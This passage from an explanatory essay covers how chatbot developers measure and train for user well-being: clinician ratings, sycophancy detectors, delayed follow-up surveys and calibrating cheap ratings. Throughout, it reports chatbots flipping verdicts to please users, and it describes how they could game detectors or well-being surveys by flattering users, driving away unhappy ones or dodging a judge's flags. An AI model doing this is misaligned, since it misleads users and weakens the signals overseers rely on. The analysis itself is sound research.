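| Self-harm and suicide | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% | About 80% |

The columns use different baselines and different conversations, so the larger figures in the second do not mean that the clinicians were stricter. "Non-compliant" means falling short of OpenAI's guides, which outside experts reviewed. In Coyne's terms, this mixes evidence from clinicians with an extension of the company's judgment.

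The clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. That would correspond to a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54 if each clinician approved half of the replies, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if each approved 80%.

OpenAI's automated tests showed bigger gains, with compliance on severe symptoms rising from 27% to 92%. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built these tests around cases where its existing models were doing badly. If some of those failures were due to chance, even an unchanged model would do better on a second attempt, so the gain may look larger than it is.

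OpenAI reports no user outcomes, so we don't know whether fewer people came to harm. User approval might not have shown an improvement either. For a later update, OpenAI tested safety summaries, part of its work on recognising risks that only become clear over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This suggests that a company can add a safeguard for a few users without annoying the rest, but also that thumbs-up ratings would give it little reason to do so.

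### Detectors of sycophancy

A cheaper addition would be a program that recognises sycophantic replies. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies one form, in which a chatbot reverses its verdict because the user prefers the opposite. The researchers asked each of 17 models 30 times whether an everyday choice was good or bad, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then asked again, stating a preference for the opposite verdict but giving no new argument. The models reversed their verdicts in 5% to 56% of replies. Across all models, reversals were more common on relationships (32%) than on health (13%).

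Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to spot these reversals from the reply alone. They measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen sycophantic reply a higher score than a randomly chosen non-sycophantic one, so guessing would score 50%. The best detector averaged 70.1%, and replies from GPT-5.6 Luna were almost impossible to classify. Detectors trained on replies from one family of models did worse on other families, though training on pooled replies from nine open models raised the score for GPT models to 79.5%.

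The researchers propose using detectors to warn users, but did not test them as a training signal. A chatbot trained against a detector could learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. Developers have a better option. Because they control the chatbot, they can ask it the same question with and without stating the user's preference, and penalise it when the verdict changes.

Neither approach would necessarily help Mara. If the chatbot would tell anyone with her story to cut off the brother, it has not reversed anything. The word "harmful" in the paper's title is also an assumption, because the researchers did not measure how the replies affected users.

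### Training on what users report later

No developer appears to have published work on training a chatbot on what users say days or weeks after a conversation, although companies may be doing it privately. Two projects come close.

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), eight people rated their conversations with language models immediately afterward and again about 44 hours later. Of 182 conversations, 71 had both ratings. Trust was the only quality that changed detectably, and it mostly fell. Ratings of harmfulness rarely changed, but when they did, people usually saw more harm than before. Eight participants are too few to establish much, but the study shows that later ratings can contain information the first ones lack. The researchers did not train a model on the ratings.

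*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) bases its training on whether the user later comes back. One model predicts the chance of a return from a finished dialogue. Another scores several candidate replies at each turn, and the highest-scoring ones become training material. The researchers considered tracking changes on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire, but judged this impossible at their scale because surveys burden users and people drop out. Returns are easy to record but ambiguous, since people who have recovered may have no reason to come back.

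Anderson and colleagues want companies to invite users to answer follow-up questions days or weeks later. The answers would be used for evaluation first, and for training only after researchers had validated them. Their example is someone who keeps asking whether a love interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. A training method that compared whole series of conversations by how much the user later regretted them could penalise this pattern, while a rating of any single reply could not.

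### What stands in the way

Follow-ups link intimate conversations to information about health and relationships, so Anderson and colleagues want them to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible. But volunteers may differ from other users, so this protection could make the answers less representative.

Waiting is another problem, because the company may have replaced the chatbot before the answers arrive. Liang and colleagues derive a limit on how much an evaluator can miss by ending follow-up early. If each week counts 10% less than the one before, four weeks of follow-up can miss up to 66% of the largest possible difference between two chatbots, and 20 weeks can miss up to 12%.

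Even when users report on their well-being soon after using a chatbot, researchers can rarely tell which reply affected it. Suppose that each of 40 replies lowers a user's well-being by 0.005 standard deviations and that the effects add up. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect of changing one reply, researchers would need about 627,000 people in each group. If they changed all 40, they would need about 390. Comparing whole versions of a chatbot is much more practical than tracing an outcome to a single reply, but developers still have to work out why one version did better.

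As in the trials, a survey can understate harm if users who got worse stop answering. If 10% of users got worse, and 20% of them replied compared with 50% of the others, only about 4% of the replies would report a decline. The missing replies could also make the worse chatbot look better, if a chatbot that makes people dependent keeps them answering.

Finally, a chatbot trained on a well-being score could learn to raise the score without improving users' well-being. If it is rewarded for good survey answers, it could learn to tell users how much progress they have made, just as Meta's chatbot learned to send love. It could also learn to drive away users who are likely to report feeling bad. Companies can make this harder by sending the survey from outside the chat, checking the answers against friends' reports or sleep records, and keeping some outcomes out of training.

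### Calibrating cheap ratings with a small sample

A company can follow a small sample of its users to find out how well its cheap ratings predict users' outcomes. Suppose it has a million users, and an LLM judge has flagged conversations with 10% of them as ones where the chatbot took the user's side without good reason.

1. The company decides in advance what counts as a bad outcome, such as being more isolated or sleeping worse after four weeks.
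2. It follows up 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged users, chosen at random within each group, and tries hard to reach those who don't answer.
3. It calculates the rate of bad outcomes in each group, say 12% among flagged users and 4% among the rest.
4. It weights these rates by the size of the groups: 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.8% of all users, with a margin of about 1.1 percentage points either way. Three quarters of the bad outcomes are among people the judge did not flag.
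5. Some of these people would have got worse anyway, so the company also follows up users whenever it randomly assigns them to an old or a new version of the chatbot. After several such tests, it can see whether versions with fewer flags really leave fewer people worse off.
6. It gives the flag more or less weight in training accordingly, and repeats the exercise as the chatbot changes.

Companies already check or adjust their training signals using measures other than users' outcomes. Han and colleagues compared ten versions of Meta's chatbot and found a correlation of 0.95 between their reward model's average score and the change in hearts from real users. They warn that very long-term signals are much harder to predict. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the language model's developers used automated graders to penalise needless follow-up questions and withheld answers,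 weighting each kind of flag by how often it agreed with human labels. The report also notes that human preferences drift, so the graders need regular recalibration. A company could follow the same procedure with users' outcomes in place of hearts or labels.

Calibration can also show that an improvement is smaller than the drop in flags suggests. If a new version halves the flags to 5% and the two rates stay the same, bad outcomes fall only from 4.8% to 4.4%. But if the chatbot has merely learned wording that the judge doesn't flag, the rate of bad outcomes among unflagged users will rise, and the company will need a fresh sample to detect the change.

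Measuring outcomes in a modest sample of users can answer some questions that votes cannot. In the previous section's worked example, the affirming reply won most comparisons but lowered average welfare by 0.155. Suppose that other events in people's lives make their welfare vary with a standard deviation of 2. A company that randomly gave users one reply or the other would need about 3,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. To learn which 5% of users the reply had hurt, it would also need to ask about their circumstances. Detecting a harm that affects one user in a thousand would require the far larger samples calculated for the trials.
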